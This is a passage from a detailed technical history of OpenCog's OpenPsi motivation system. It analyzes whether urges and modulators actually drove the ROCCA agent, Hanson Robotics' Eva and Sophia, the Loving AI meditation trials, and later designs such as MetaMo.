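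The gain is large, and the agent's random behavior in the first round serves as a basic comparison. But the task was easy. The researchers had replaced Minecraft's ordinary controls with high-level actions such as "go to the key", so the agent never had to learn to walk. Its perceptions were also high-level, such as "holding the key". The researchers call the results preliminary, leave a rigorous evaluation to a later paper and warn that success in such a simple environment may not indicate how ROCCA would do elsewhere. They also don't compare ROCCA with a simpler learning program, which could probably have handled a task with three useful actions.

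ROCCA would get slower in a richer world. Each cycle takes longer as the agent accumulates observations and rules, and it cannot forget any of them. The developers planned to add ECAN, OpenCog's attention system, so that the agent could focus on part of what it knows.

### Why ROCCA doesn't test demands or modulators

ROCCA has no demand or modulator that an experimenter could change to see whether a different action follows. Its goal in every cycle is to obtain a reward within the next few steps. The environment rewards a diamond whether the agent has collected none or fifty, and collecting more diamonds never changes the goal. In this respect ROCCA is like the hedgehog whose programmer had fixed its urges. ROCCA does respond to its context and, unlike the hedgehog, it learns.

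ROCCA's success is therefore evidence that an agent can learn rules linking a context, an action and a goal, chain them together and benefit from them. This matters for OpenPsi, which used rules of this form but had not been shown to learn them. If ROCCA had failed, the failure would have indicated a problem with the rules, the miner, the reasoner or the method of choosing actions, and would not have counted for or against Psi theory's account of motivation. Even ROCCA's exploration comes from having little evidence about an action, not from falling competence as in Dörner's creature.

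Demands would also make the learning harder. Fishgram's battery rule succeeds whenever the energy goal becomes better satisfied, but eating can't raise an energy level that is already full. Suppose a robot eats ten batteries, six when its energy is low and four when it is full. The rule gets a strength of 0.6, although eating worked every time the robot needed it. To learn that eating works when energy is low, the robot would have to include its own energy level in the rule's context.

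Modulators could distort the evidence in a similar way. A robot that built towers mostly while agitated, with a low resolution level, would see many of them fall and might conclude that building towers rarely works. Once it had calmed down, the rule's truth value would be too low, and the robot might not try again often enough to correct it.

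## Eva, an animated Hanson Robotics character: hand-written behavior and chat rules

Eva was an animated head from Hanson Robotics that watched people through a webcam and reacted when they came and went. At first it did so without OpenPsi. *eva-owyl* describes a demonstration from about April 2015 in which Eva changed its expression, nodded, blinked and appeared to breathe. The demonstration used no chatbot or OpenCog software. Eva was controlled by a behavior tree, in which a programmer had specified which conditions to check, in what order, and what to do when one was met.

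In the same month, the developers opened a repository for OpenCog's *Eva Robot ROS Sensory+Motor API* (2015), usually known as ros-behavior-scripting. (ROS, the Robot Operating System, passes messages between a robot's programs.) They wanted theatrical performers to be able to script scenes for Eva in a form that the Atomspace could run. They hoped that the urges of Psi theory would eventually control the character, so that it would no longer be a puppet.

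### What Eva perceived and how it reacted

*eva-opencog* lists the programs between the camera and the screen. One captured video from the webcam, a second detected faces, a third converted their positions into 3D coordinates, and a fourth drew Eva in Blender, an animation program. OpenCog's *ros-behavior-scripting* also mentions sound direction, loudness, and the names of people whom separate software had recognized. That recognition software had difficulty even with known faces.

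Linas Vepstas explained what OpenCog did with this information in *World Models*, a draft he sent to the project's mailing list in September 2016. Eva's model of the world was a list of the faces visible to the camera and their coordinates. Only people in the camera's view counted as being in the room, so Eva couldn't distinguish someone who had gone home from someone who had stepped aside. Eva could respond by turning its head, moving only its eyes, playing one of about fifteen facial expressions, or making gestures such as nodding and yawning.

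The Python version of 2015 used these abilities as follows:

- If somebody entered an empty room, Eva looked surprised and began to interact with them.
- If Eva was already interacting with someone, a random draw determined whether it glanced at a newcomer. A glance became more likely once the interaction had lasted a while.
- If the person Eva was interacting with left, it looked sad, confused or surprised, or recoiled. If someone else left, it glanced at the spot or ignored the departure.
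- If the room stayed empty, Eva looked bored, looked around, yawned and went to sleep.

The developers refer to "scripted behaviors" in *eva_behavior*, the documentation for this version. The growing chance of a glance comes from a timer that a programmer connected to this one kind of choice, though a viewer could easily take it for waning interest in the conversation. The timer does work a little like a demand for novelty, since its value changes with Eva's own history and alters what Eva does. But a demand for novelty in OpenPsi would also compete with other demands, and Eva could satisfy it in any way that a rule allowed.

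In the *OpenPsi review* discussion, Vepstas described similar timers in the later OpenCog code. An instruction might tell Eva to do something if it hadn't done something else for about ten seconds, with the exact delay chosen at random from a distribution with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2. Random delays make a character seem less mechanical, but they don't depend on its needs.

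### One departure, from the camera to the glance

Suppose that two people are sitting in front of the webcam and one of them walks away. The face detector loses the face. In the Python version, it then sent a message containing the word "exit" and the face's identifier, according to *eva_behavior*. The first OpenCog version instead had a main loop, which is preserved in a code change titled *Merge pull request #52 from linas/cle*. The loop paused for about a tenth of a second on each pass and checked these conditions in order:

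1. Has an operator told Eva to skip interaction?
2. Has someone requested an interaction?
3. Did someone arrive?
4. Did someone leave?
5. Is anyone visible?

The loop ran the response to the first condition that held and ignored the rest until the next pass. If none held, it ran a routine for when nothing was happening. In our example, the fourth condition holds, so Eva runs the sequence for a departure, which begins with a glance at where she last saw the person.

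This version of Eva did not use OpenPsi. If one person arrived just as another left, Eva would respond to the arrival first because a programmer had put arrivals higher in the loop's order. No value, such as a level of loneliness, could change that order.

A comment in the same file marks the loop as old and replaced by "newer, OpenPsi-based behavior rules". The replacement probably came before mid-September 2016, because GitHub numbers pull requests in order and *World Models* already links to number 80. The table shows what the replacement could have changed.

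| Step | In the old loop | With OpenPsi-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| The camera software loses a face | Face detector | Face detector |
| Eva registers a departure | Hand-written test | Hand-written test |
| Eva responds to the departure and not to something else | Fixed order | **OpenPsi's choice among rules** |
| Eva glances and updates its record of the room | Hand-written sequence | Hand-written sequence |
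| The eyes move on screen | Blender animation | Blender animation |

OpenPsi could thus decide at most one step, although an important one. The comment doesn't show whether Eva's demands decided it, because it doesn't specify the new rules' goals or mention any demand that changed. If each behavior rule had a goal whose urge rose and fell, Eva might ignore someone leaving when it had had enough company. If the urges were constant, the rules would reproduce a programmer's ranking, much like the old loop with some randomness added.

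The change to OpenPsi was also incomplete in June 2016, when Vepstas said that part of the behavior file should become several separate OpenPsi rules and that short fixed sequences would remain even afterwards. This fits the comment about the old loop if OpenPsi chose between large blocks of behavior that programmers had not yet divided. A demand can't influence a choice inside a block, so if glancing at the empty chair and looking sad belong to the same block, Eva will never do one without the other.

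*World Models* ends with a list of planned work, including several items about people coming and going. When Eva recognized somebody entering the room, it should say hello and, "depending on psi," choose among three or four silent greetings, such as a nod. It should say goodbye when the last person left, and it should not get sleepy while somebody was visible. Vepstas also suggested that Eva could answer "Why did you smile?" by explaining OpenPsi's recent decisions. A record of those decisions would have been good evidence of Eva's motives, but this feature was still only planned in September 2016.

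In the 2017 mailing-list thread *Inference control problem and autonomous BDI agent as its solutions*, a participant asked how Eva could work if it wasn't an agent. Ben Goertzel answered that OpenPsi had a role in OpenCog similar to that of BDI, a common design in which a program chooses its intentions by comparing its beliefs and desires. His answer describes OpenPsi's place in the architecture, but it doesn't establish that a desire caused any particular glance or greeting.

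### Telling Eva to look happy

Eva also obeyed spoken or typed commands. Vepstas (2016), in *Embodied Language*, insisted that this code "*actually works*" and could be demonstrated "on a good day". If somebody said "Look happy!", the program did the following:

1. A parser identified the grammatical relations between the words.
2. Hand-written rules recognized a command and converted it into a small internal language. More than a hundred English words led to the fifteen or so expressions, so "puzzlement" and "perplexity" both produced the confused face.
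3. The grammar of the internal language settled ambiguities. "Look" could mean turning the eyes or making a face, but only the second goes with "happy".
4. The program played the animation and recorded the new expression in Eva's model of itself.

In the general part of *World Models*, Vepstas writes that OpenPsi modulates the decision about what to do after hearing a sentence. According to his review of the prototype, however, a small improvised rule engine cycled through all the rules, and Eva always performed the resulting action "without question". Vepstas intended OpenPsi to replace this engine. Until then, a demand for sleep or company would not have changed how promptly Eva looked happy when told to.

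The code recorded Eva's new expression separately from performing it. Vepstas considered this a bug, since Eva should update its model of itself only if it decided to act. The mistake did no harm while Eva obeyed every command, but if OpenPsi had been able to refuse one, the model would have recorded an expression Eva never made.

### What an emotional state meant in Eva

Eva's model of itself contained a "current emotional state". In *World Models*, Vepstas remarks that "current facial expression" would be a more accurate name. When this state was "happy", the program had recorded that Eva's face was showing the happy animation.

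In Psi theory, anger changes how an agent plans and perceives, but Eva would search for faces and parse sentences the same way whether or not her expression was angry.

Two other variables in the code come closer to an internal state. One recorded whether Eva was asleep, awake or bored, and the other whether the last thing said to the chatbot was friendly or negative. Hand-written conditions could test both variables, so they could affect Eva's behavior. If a rule made Eva yawn whenever the first variable was "bored", changing that variable alone would produce a yawn. But the first variable had three fixed settings, whereas a modulator such as activation varies by degrees and affects many processes at once.

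These variables were in the file for Eva's model of itself, outside OpenPsi. Vepstas made the same distinction in the 2018 discussion that CICS-Oleg started, when he wrote that emotions were "not what's in openpsi" and referred readers to the directory opencog/eva for a more accurate description. According to OpenCog, the developers had moved the rest of the code from ros-behavior-scripting to that directory.

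An encyclopedia article on OpenCog, reproduced by EncycloReader, instead credits OpenPsi with emotion modeling for Hanson Robotics robots. The article may refer to later robots, or to the dynamics module, which did calculate psychological variables. For Eva in 2016, Vepstas's account is better evidence because he worked on the code and went through it file by file. His account indicates that Eva's emotional states came from separate code, though somebody could have connected a modulator to Eva's expressions at another time.

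### Finding one chat rule among 200,000

Eva's chatbot was poorly connected to its behavior. In a note in the old main loop, a programmer complains that the room could be empty and Eva asleep while the chatbot was "still smiling and yabbering". One remedy was to put talking and moving under the same system for choosing actions. The developers loaded almost 200,000 ready-made conversation rules, written in the chatbot markup language AIML, as OpenPsi rules.

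Vepstas's laptop took 15 minutes to evaluate all the rules, or 4.5 milliseconds per rule. To answer within a second, the program could have evaluated only about 220 rules, roughly one in 900. Even a computer a hundred times as fast would have taken nine seconds to find a reply.

Ordinary AIML programs avoid the problem with a trie, a tree in which each branch is a word. To find a reply to "I am an astronaut", the program follows the branches for "I", "am", "an" and "astronaut", and never checks rules that begin with "what". OpenCog's DualLink likewise used the visitor's sentence to look up the stored patterns that fit it directly. These might include both the exact sentence and "I am an *X*".

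Neither method covers the rest of a rule's context. The astronaut rule also requires that the current topic be "astronaut", and another rule might depend on who is in the room. Vepstas wanted every part of a context to come with a quick way to find the relevant information. The program stored the current topic in a known place, for example, so it didn't need to search the whole Atomspace for it. Goertzel suggested that a programmer could also mark which condition to check first.

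Nil Geisweiller instead proposed letting ECAN, OpenCog's attention system, narrow the search, though Vepstas doubted it could. Geisweiller suggested that attention could reach a rule through its meaning or through Hebbian links, which connect things that have tended to be important together.

Vepstas's objection is strongest for rules that the robot has never used. Hebbian links are learned from past use, and the astronaut rule has none until an astronaut visits. Links from words to rules would solve this, but common words would spread attention very thinly. If "I" appeared in 20,000 rules and divided its attention equally, each rule would receive a 20,000th. "Astronaut" would work much better because it is rare, but an index can already find the rules that contain it. Attention would be more useful for parts of the context that have no exact words to look up, such as what the robot has been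 doing for the last few minutes.

The import later stopped working. In 2018, mhatta found that a demand function was missing, and OpenPsi's developers had also removed the functions for finding exact matches and DualLink matches. Amen Belayneh first suggested that OpenCog stop installing the AIML module, then offered to recover the old functions from the project's history.

### A demand that every chat rule shares

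The astronaut rule names an "AIML chat demand" with a value of 0.97. If all the chat rules name the same demand, its value multiplies all their weights equally, so it can't help OpenPsi choose among them. It can affect only a choice between chatting and something else.

Suppose a visitor says "I am an astronaut" and two chat rules match. Before the demand is factored in, the astronaut rule has a weight of 1.0 and a general reply to "I am an *X*" has a weight of 0.5. Eva could also yawn, which serves a different goal and has a final weight of 0.3. These weights are invented.

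| Contribution of the chat demand | Ask about missions | General reply | Yawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 11% | 67% |

As the chat demand weakens, Eva yawns more, but it remains twice as likely to ask about missions as to give the general reply. If OpenPsi added the demand to each weight instead of multiplying, this ratio would change with the demand, but asking about missions would always be more likely. With only those two replies to choose from, Eva would ask about missions 57% of the time at a demand of 0.97 and 65% of the time at 0.10.

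It is also unclear whether 0.97 measured the strength of Eva's urge to talk or how well that demand was satisfied, on a scale where 1 is full. In the first case, the urge was very strong. In the second, it was only 0.03, and Eva would yawn 87% of the time. The rule doesn't show whether any code changed the number during a conversation.

Even the choice between talking and yawning may not have depended on the demand. The older version of OpenPsi had a function named "psi-step-per-demand", which suggests that it chose a rule separately for each demand. Chat rules would then have competed only with other chat rules, and the demand, being the same for all of them, would not have affected the choice. *World Models* describes a more useful arrangement, in which the changing importance of goals determines which class of rules OpenPsi uses. The chat demand could then determine when Eva talked, but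 her words would still depend on the visitor's sentence, the topic and the fixed truth values of the rules. An ordinary AIML program, which has no demands, could ask the same question about missions if given the same sentence and topic.

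## Sophia and the GHOST dialogue system: OpenPsi in public robots

Hanson Robotics first showed the humanoid robot Sophia in public in March 2016, and it became far better known than Eva. It appeared on talk shows, spoke at the United Nations and received Saudi citizenship. Goertzel was the company's chief scientist at the time, and OpenCog was one of several programs that could run the robot. Authors who wanted OpenCog to choose Sophia's words wrote the dialogue in GHOST, a system that stores its rules as OpenPsi rules.

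### From a line of dialogue to an OpenPsi rule

GHOST accepts rules in the style of ChatScript, a language for writing chatbots. The manual, ChatScript (2011), describes a script as a series of rules and a conversation as a series of volleys, in which the person enters a sentence or two and the program replies with one or two of its own. According to *OpenCog*, GHOST can also take in visual information and control a robot's movements.

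An author might write this rule, invented here as an example:

u: (nervous) Let us take a slow breath together.

The letter *u* marks a reply to something the person says, the word in brackets is the pattern to look for, and the rest is the reply. The rule then passes through these steps:

1. GHOST stores it in the Atomspace as an OpenPsi rule. The context is that the person has said something containing "nervous", and the action is to speak the reply.
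2. The author can attach a goal, such as "complete the breathing exercise".
3. In a conversation, somebody says, "I feel a bit nervous." Speech recognition software turns this into text, and the rule matches. So does a second rule, which answers any sentence containing "I feel" with "Tell me more about that" and serves the goal "let the person talk".
4. OpenPsi's selector weights the two rules and picks one.
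5. The robot speaks the reply, along with any facial expression or gesture that the author included.

If the selector multiplies its inputs and the two rules differ only in their urges, the robot will suggest a breath two times in three when the urge is 0.6 for the exercise and 0.3 for letting the person talk. If finishing the exercise lowers the first urge to 0.1, the robot will say "Tell me more about that" three times in four. If no code updates the urges, the odds stay at two to one for the whole conversation. As with Eva's chat rules, the urge doesn't affect the choice if both rules share a goal.

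The fullest account of goals in a real GHOST conversation comes from Loving AI, a project in which Sophia guided people through meditation. Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues write in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare* that the goals often related to "engaging in different parts of dialogue interaction". So at least some rules had distinct goals, but how many is unknown.

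Many of the rules may not have had OpenPsi goals. Ecosyste.ms' *loving-ai-ghost* describes the GHOST version of the dialogue as a port of the project's ChatScript files and dates its repository to May 2018, a month before the experiment that used it. ChatScript rules don't have OpenPsi goals, so the team had to add them during or after the port. In Osiris' *Plan*, an undated project page, Sophia's developers describe adding "goal-directed structures" to the rule base as ongoing research.

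It is also unknown whether any urge changed during a conversation. Mossbridge and colleagues refer to "dynamic urge levels" and report that OpenPsi gave more or less weight to parts of the dialogue depending on how willing a participant seemed to do the practices. They give no values for the urges and no rule for updating them. When a participant declines to meditate, a program could lower the urge behind meditation, making every later invitation less likely. But contexts alone could produce the same behavior. For example, a rule could match "no thanks" and move on to another topic without changing any urge.

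Even if the urges did change, they would differ from those in Psi theory. Dörner's creature gets thirsty again after it drinks, whereas a goal such as "do the first meditation" is finished when the meditation ends, so its urge would not return. The urge could still determine the robot's next reply, but the robot would be working through stages that somebody had planned for the session.

### What controlled Sophia in public

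In a post of June 2018, Goertzel lists three systems that had operated Sophia:

- A "timeline editor" plays a script. The company used it for preprogrammed speeches and occasionally for interviews with questions supplied in advance.
- A chatbot chooses from a large stock of reply templates, based on the context and a limited understanding of what the person said. It sometimes takes a reply from an online source or generates one partly at random.
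- OpenCog, which he describes as still mostly in research and development.

Goertzel writes that most public appearances used the first two, and that OpenCog had become stable enough to control the robot in real time only in "the last few months". OpenCog therefore can't have been Sophia's usual control system in 2016 and 2017, when the robot became famous, although it may have run occasional demonstrations.

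Other accounts agree with his. Riccio (2021), who was Hanson Robotics' creative director from 2018 to early 2019, reports in *Sophia Robot* that 90% of the early events were scripted, citing Jeanne Lim, the company's marketing chief at the time. As the software developed, Sophia moved between scripts and the chatbot. Audrey Brown, one of the robot's writers, told him in 2018 that the chatbot used Google's servers to turn a person's speech into a lowercase sentence without punctuation, and that ChatScript, the "main hub for verbal and gestural responses", then found a reply.

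Quartz interviewed Goertzel in 2017 and described three versions of Sophia: one that recited speeches, a chatbot, and a platform the developers used for AI research. The research version had no witty prewritten replies, but it could answer simple questions, such as whether a door was open. Visitors would probably have found it the least impressive.

The table lists appearances and trials for which there is a specific account of the software.

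| Appearance or trial | What supplied the robot's words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial General Intelligence conference, 2016 | OpenCog's dialogue system, with language models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels | Goertzel |
| *The Tonight Show*, 2017 | Prewritten lines, probably chosen by the chatbot | Quartz |
| United Nations, 2017 | Prewritten lines | Quartz |
| Interview with Arnold Schwarzenegger, Ukraine, 2017 | Rehearsed script | Riccio |
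| Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, 2017 | Script for a 20-minute speech, then the chatbot for questions | Riccio |
| First Loving AI experiment, 2017 | ChatScript | Mossbridge and colleagues |
| NATO, March 2018 | Script | Riccio |
| Meditation with Deepak Chopra, Tucson, 2018 | Chatbot | Riccio |
| Rhode Island School of Design, 2018 | Script rehearsed with the school's president | Riccio |
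| Second Loving AI experiment, June 2018 | OpenPsi and GHOST | Mossbridge and colleagues |
| CogX conference, London, June 2018 | Script by Riccio | Riccio |
| National Museum, Addis Ababa, July 2018 | Script | Riccio |

The list likely favors scripted appearances, because Riccio helped write the scripts and remembers them, while unscripted conversations have no script to serve as a record. It is unknown what software Sophia used at the investment conference in Riyadh where Saudi Arabia announced the robot's citizenship.

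A robot can run OpenCog without using OpenPsi, and only the second Loving AI experiment has a documented role for OpenPsi. The 2016 demonstration ran on OpenCog, but Goertzel attributes the dialogue largely to the language models and doesn't mention motives. In the same post, he describes another 2016 OpenCog demonstration, in which Han, Sophia's "brother", did simple logic problems with PLN, the reasoning system.

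GHOST may also have run at public events that nobody has identified. According to Osiris, developers had connected it to HEAD, Sophia's main control software, and were using the two together in their offices, in research trials and at "some of our public events". The Tucson session more likely used ChatScript, because Riccio calls it a chatbot session and elsewhere distinguishes the chatbot from OpenCog. But it could conceivably have used GHOST, which *OpenCog* also describes as a chatbot.

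Goertzel's three systems don't include a person typing or choosing replies during a conversation. In the Loving AI trials, staff could intervene through a browser, and did so at least once. It is unknown how often anyone did the same on stage, for example to start a speech at the right moment or skip a line that no longer made sense.

### Meditating with Sophia

Loving AI was a collaboration between the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California, Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation. Its leaders, Julia Mossbridge and Goertzel, wanted a robot to help people reach self-transcendence, a state in which they feel less absorbed in themselves and more loving toward others. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and feelings of love before and after talking with the robot. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the conversation would be about self-transcendence.

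In *Loving AI*, Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues (2017) reported on ten participants in Hong Kong in September 2017. These ten are probably among the 26 participants in the first of the two experiments that Mossbridge and colleagues later described.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Hong Kong, 2017 | Palo Alto, California, June 2018 |
| Participants | 26 | 36, of whom the abstract counts 35 |
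| Conversation partner | Sophia | Sophia, an avatar with a face and voice, or a voice alone |
| Length of conversation | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Choice of words | ChatScript | OpenPsi and GHOST |
| Feelings of love | Increased (*p* < 0.002) | Increased (*p* < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | Increased (*p* < 0.02) | Increased (*p* < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | Increased (*p* < 0.005) | No significant change |
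| Arousal | No significant change | No significant change |
| Heart rate variability | Increased (*p* < 0.02) | Not measured |

A small *p* value means that a change this large would be unlikely if feelings hadn't changed on average. It doesn't show what caused the change. The researchers took the increase in heart rate variability as a sign of less mental load. In the second experiment, a neural network that classified emotions from participants' faces also detected less anger and disgust, but more sadness, as the session went on.

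Carole Griggs and Ted Strauss wrote the meditations and conversations. In the early trials, Sophia gave an instruction, paused, and continued after a set time or when the participant spoke. By the second experiment, OpenPsi weighted the parts of the dialogue, GHOST contained the prewritten phrases and facial movements, and Google's software recognized the participants' speech.

Accounts differ about when the team began using OpenPsi. In a later article for Big Think, Mossbridge writes that the team coded "a string of logical statements" within OpenPsi in 2017. According to the 2018 paper, the first experiment used ChatScript, and Goertzel, writing in the month of the second experiment, also says that the pilot ran on a fairly simple chatbot script. These two accounts were written closer to the events and are probably right. In their report on the pilot, Goertzel and colleagues name OpenCog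 and a new model of motivation among the robot's technologies, but they list fuller integration of that model as work for the next six months.

The new model extended OpenPsi with a theory by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, in which emotions result from a person's appraisal of how events affect their needs, goals and values. In principle, a participant's refusal to continue might count as bad for one of Sophia's goals, change its modulators and thereby affect how it chose its next reply. Mossbridge and colleagues describe goals and urges in the second experiment but not modulators, so it is unknown whether this part of the design was running.

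Sophia's face mostly copied the participant's. In the first experiment, a camera in the robot's chest tracked facial movements, and the robot reproduced them at once, including blinks and closed eyes. In the second, cameras in the robot's eyes fed a neural network that sorted expressions into happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral, with an accuracy of 63% on test images. GHOST then played a matching expression about two seconds later. Mossbridge writes in Big Think that the team made exceptions for anger and disgust, which Sophia met with a sad or neutral expression. The 2018 paper doesn't mention these exceptions. With or without them, a fixed rule linked Sophia's expression to the participant's, so a change in an urge would not have affected it.

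### A benefit to participants and the question of OpenPsi

Feelings of love increased in the first experiment, which used ChatScript for the dialogue, so the benefit didn't depend on OpenPsi. The second experiment can't show that OpenPsi improved the results, because the place, participants, session length and mirroring changed along with the dialogue software.

The three groups in the second experiment provide a better comparison. OpenPsi directed the conversations in all of them, but unconditional love increased in the group that met the robot (*p* < 0.05) and less clearly in the group that saw the avatar (*p* < 0.07), while it hardly changed in the group that heard only a voice. If this difference is real, it suggests that the face contributed to the increase, and the face largely followed the participant. But each group had only about a dozen people, and the researchers don't report a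 direct comparison between groups. They take the difference as evidence that the technology produced the effect, rather than participants' wish to please. That is possible, but people may also be more eager to please a robot that is looking at them.

A fault in the pilot illustrates the problem. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, was monitoring a session from the hall when he noticed that Sophia had said nothing for eight minutes. No dialogue software was choosing the robot's actions during that time. Through the window in the door, he saw the participant sitting serenely with his eyes closed. Sophia's eyes were closed too, because the team had added blink mirroring the night before. After some hesitation, Monroe prompted the robot to continue. The participant later described a transcendent experience, which Monroe suspected might have been less profound without the malfunction.

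Neither experiment had a control group that meditated without the technology, for example by listening to a recording. Such a group would help show whether Sophia benefits people. To learn whether OpenPsi governs Sophia, the researchers would have to run the same conversations with and without the urges frozen and compare the robot's replies. Participants might feel equally loving in both versions even if the replies differed.

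Goertzel called the second study "not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog" and said its advantage was that perception, action and language could work together more flexibly. This flexibility is useful for engineering, but it doesn't require an urge that changes.

### The dispute over Sophia's autonomy

In January 2018, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, shared *Business Insider*'s interview with Sophia and called the robot "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI". He also accused the outlet of being "complicit in this scam", *Business Insider* reported. Experts who had examined the robot's open-source code told Quartz that Sophia was best described as a chatbot with a face. Mind Matters' *2019 AI Hype Countdown #10* (2019) objected to the use of "partially scripted interactions as if they were real communication", and singled out Sophia's statement that it hoped to go to school,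 make art and start a business.

There is much stronger evidence that Sophia had hidden writers than that she had a hidden operator, which is what "Wizard-of-Oz" usually means. Riccio wrote or directed several of the scripts and quotes from them at length, including one in which Sophia wants to study art. He attributes Sophia's best-known line, "Okay, I want to destroy humans", to Brown and says she wrote such lines to attract media attention, which they did.

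In reply, Goertzel told *Business Insider* that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He had also published descriptions of its control systems, and he said that he and David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, preferred to appear with the robot when they couldn't predict its next words. On its website, the company calls Sophia a "hybrid human-AI intelligence" whose words are sometimes autonomous and sometimes come from writers.

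Goertzel's statements support his reply, but Hanson was less careful. When Jimmy Fallon asked on *The Tonight Show* whether Sophia was basically alive, Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." He may have been joking, since this was a comedy program, but he had just explained that the robot used AI to understand conversation and form relationships. Viewers would have had to read a blog or a technology website to learn about the scripts. Goertzel himself asked whether posting clear information online was enough. It probably wasn't for a television audience, and the critics were right on this point.

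Riccio defends Sophia as a work of art. He concedes that writing its lines "undermines the claim and veracity of her AI functionality", but thinks people should judge the robot as a performance about the future, not as state-of-the-art AI. He adds that professors and lawyers also work from scripts. This is a fair answer to anyone who considers Sophia worthless, but it doesn't settle whether the company misled people, since theater audiences know that an actor has learned the lines. A lawyer can also abandon a prepared speech in response to the judge, whereas Sophia's timeline editor plays what a writer has put in it.

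The two sides argued about scripts, chatbots and understanding, and OpenPsi hardly came up. A chatbot that selects its own reply is more autonomous than a robot reciting a speech, but it can select replies without having any needs. Sophia's remarks about its feelings do not show that it has needs either. In a script for a 2017 Ernst and Young banking seminar, Sophia says that it feels great and that its "default emotion is to be happy". Hank Gerba, a member of the writing team, prepared the script with the event's sponsors.

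## Redesigns for Hyperon and for conversational agents

By 2021, OpenCog's developers had moved the parts of the project they still maintained into separate repositories, leaving OpenPsi and GHOST in the old one. On its front page, *OpenCog*, the developers call the remaining code obsolete, send readers to the newer repositories, and warn that some tests fail and others won't run. Later work on OpenPsi is mostly a partial port to new software and a series of designs on paper.

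### The port to MeTTa

Hyperon is a substantial revision of OpenCog with its own programming language, MeTTa (short for Meta Type Talk). In TrueAGI's *hyperon-experimental*, the developers describe the software as "pre-alpha", meaning even basic parts may still change. OpenPsi was written for the older system, so anyone who wants it in Hyperon has to rewrite it.

One contributor did some of this work in a project named hyperon-openpsi. On a portfolio page titled *OpenCog Hyperon* (also the title of the 2023 paper on the new software), the contributor claims a "functional port" of OpenPsi's demand modeling. The page has no test results, sample output or example of an agent choosing an action. The contributor also expands "OpenPsi" as "Open Probabilistic Syllogistic Inference", although the name comes from Dörner's Psi theory.

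Even if the claim is right, a port of the demand model might only compute an energy level and an urge. It is unknown whether the code passes the urges to a rule selector or runs the rule the selector picks.

### MetaMo: goals and modulators as one state

In August 2025, SingularityNET, the organization that Goertzel runs, announced MetaMo, a mathematical framework for the motives of an AGI that can rewrite its own goals. The ideas behind it are older. Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations*, builds on a theory of intelligence by a researcher known as Weaver, in which two tendencies lie behind most of what a mind does:

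- Individuation is survival as a distinct individual, under uncertain conditions and with limited resources.
- Self-transcendence is growth into something that the present system can barely foresee. One version of a program might write the next, which writes another, each with only a crude idea of its successor.

These tendencies conflict. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, poses the engineering problem of how to let an AGI upgrade itself in ways its earlier versions would not have foreseen while keeping certain critical properties the same.

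MetaMo turns individuation and transcendence into "overgoals", which sit above the agent's ordinary goals. Lian and Goertzel connected the framework to OpenPsi in *Embodying Abstract Motivational Principles in Concrete AGI Systems*, a paper for the AGI 2025 conference. Anna Mikeda and Goertzel summarize the mathematics in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*. The agent's motivational state combines goals and modulators:

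*X* = *G* × *M*

Here *G* contains every possible setting of the goals and *M* every possible setting of the modulators. A single state is one combination, such as a strong goal of helping a user together with high arousal. In each cycle, a process called appraisal (Ψ) works out what the situation means for this state, and then a decision process (*D*) chooses what to do about it. The whole cycle is

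*F* = *D* ∘ Ψ

which means "apply Ψ, then *D*". MetaMo requires this cycle to satisfy a contraction condition:

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*) + *ε*, with *c* < 1

Here *x* and *y* are two motivational states, *d* measures the distance between them, and *ε* is a small allowance. Suppose two copies of an agent face the same situations, but one starts much more agitated, so their states are 0.50 apart. With *c* at 0.8 and *ε* at 0.01 (invented values), they can be at most 0.41 apart after one cycle and 0.34 after two. This maximum keeps shrinking toward *ε*/(1 − *c*), which is 0.05, so a passing shock can't cause the agent's motives to drift ever further from where they would have been.

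Mikeda and Goertzel say that in practice the condition also stops small disturbances from growing into large differences in behavior. The inequality alone doesn't guarantee that. Two nearly identical agents may be almost equally inclined to answer a question or ask one. If a tiny difference makes one answer and the other ask, the user will respond differently to each, and the agents will then face different situations.

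The condition also can't sensibly apply to everything an agent knows. Mikeda and Goertzel expand the motivational state to include models of the world, the agent itself and the user, so that the agent can tell a stranger from someone it has talked with for months. If this whole state had to contract, two copies of the agent with different memories of a user would end up nearly alike.

Some MetaMo code exists. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a notice on the Hyperon forum, links to a repository with code and user documentation but doesn't describe what an agent did with the code. PANews' *SingularityNET Launches MetaMo, an AGI Motivation System Framework* (2025) reports only that SingularityNET would show a "conceptual application" through examples of an online research assistant.

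### What a conversational agent needs

Mikeda and Goertzel's own design, from June 2026, is for agents that mainly talk. They object that most such agents run on large language models with no explicit motives, so any apparent motive comes from a prompt or training. They want motives stored as variables that people can inspect and that constrain what the agent does.

The agent's needs include competence, reducing uncertainty and affiliation, which all have counterparts in Dörner's theory. The others are affinity (the quality of being with a particular person), legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. As with OpenPsi's demands, the agent tries to keep each need within a target band rather than maximize it, since a user who is doing well, for example, doesn't need constant nurturing.

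The equation for an urge is

urge = *ω* × *φ*(*t* − *n*)

where *t* is the target for the need, *ω* is its importance, and *φ* is a function that, like the square in MicroPsi's later formula, can keep urges weak for small gaps. Mikeda and Goertzel don't specify *φ* exactly. The examples below use *φ*(*g*) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*g* − 0.5))).

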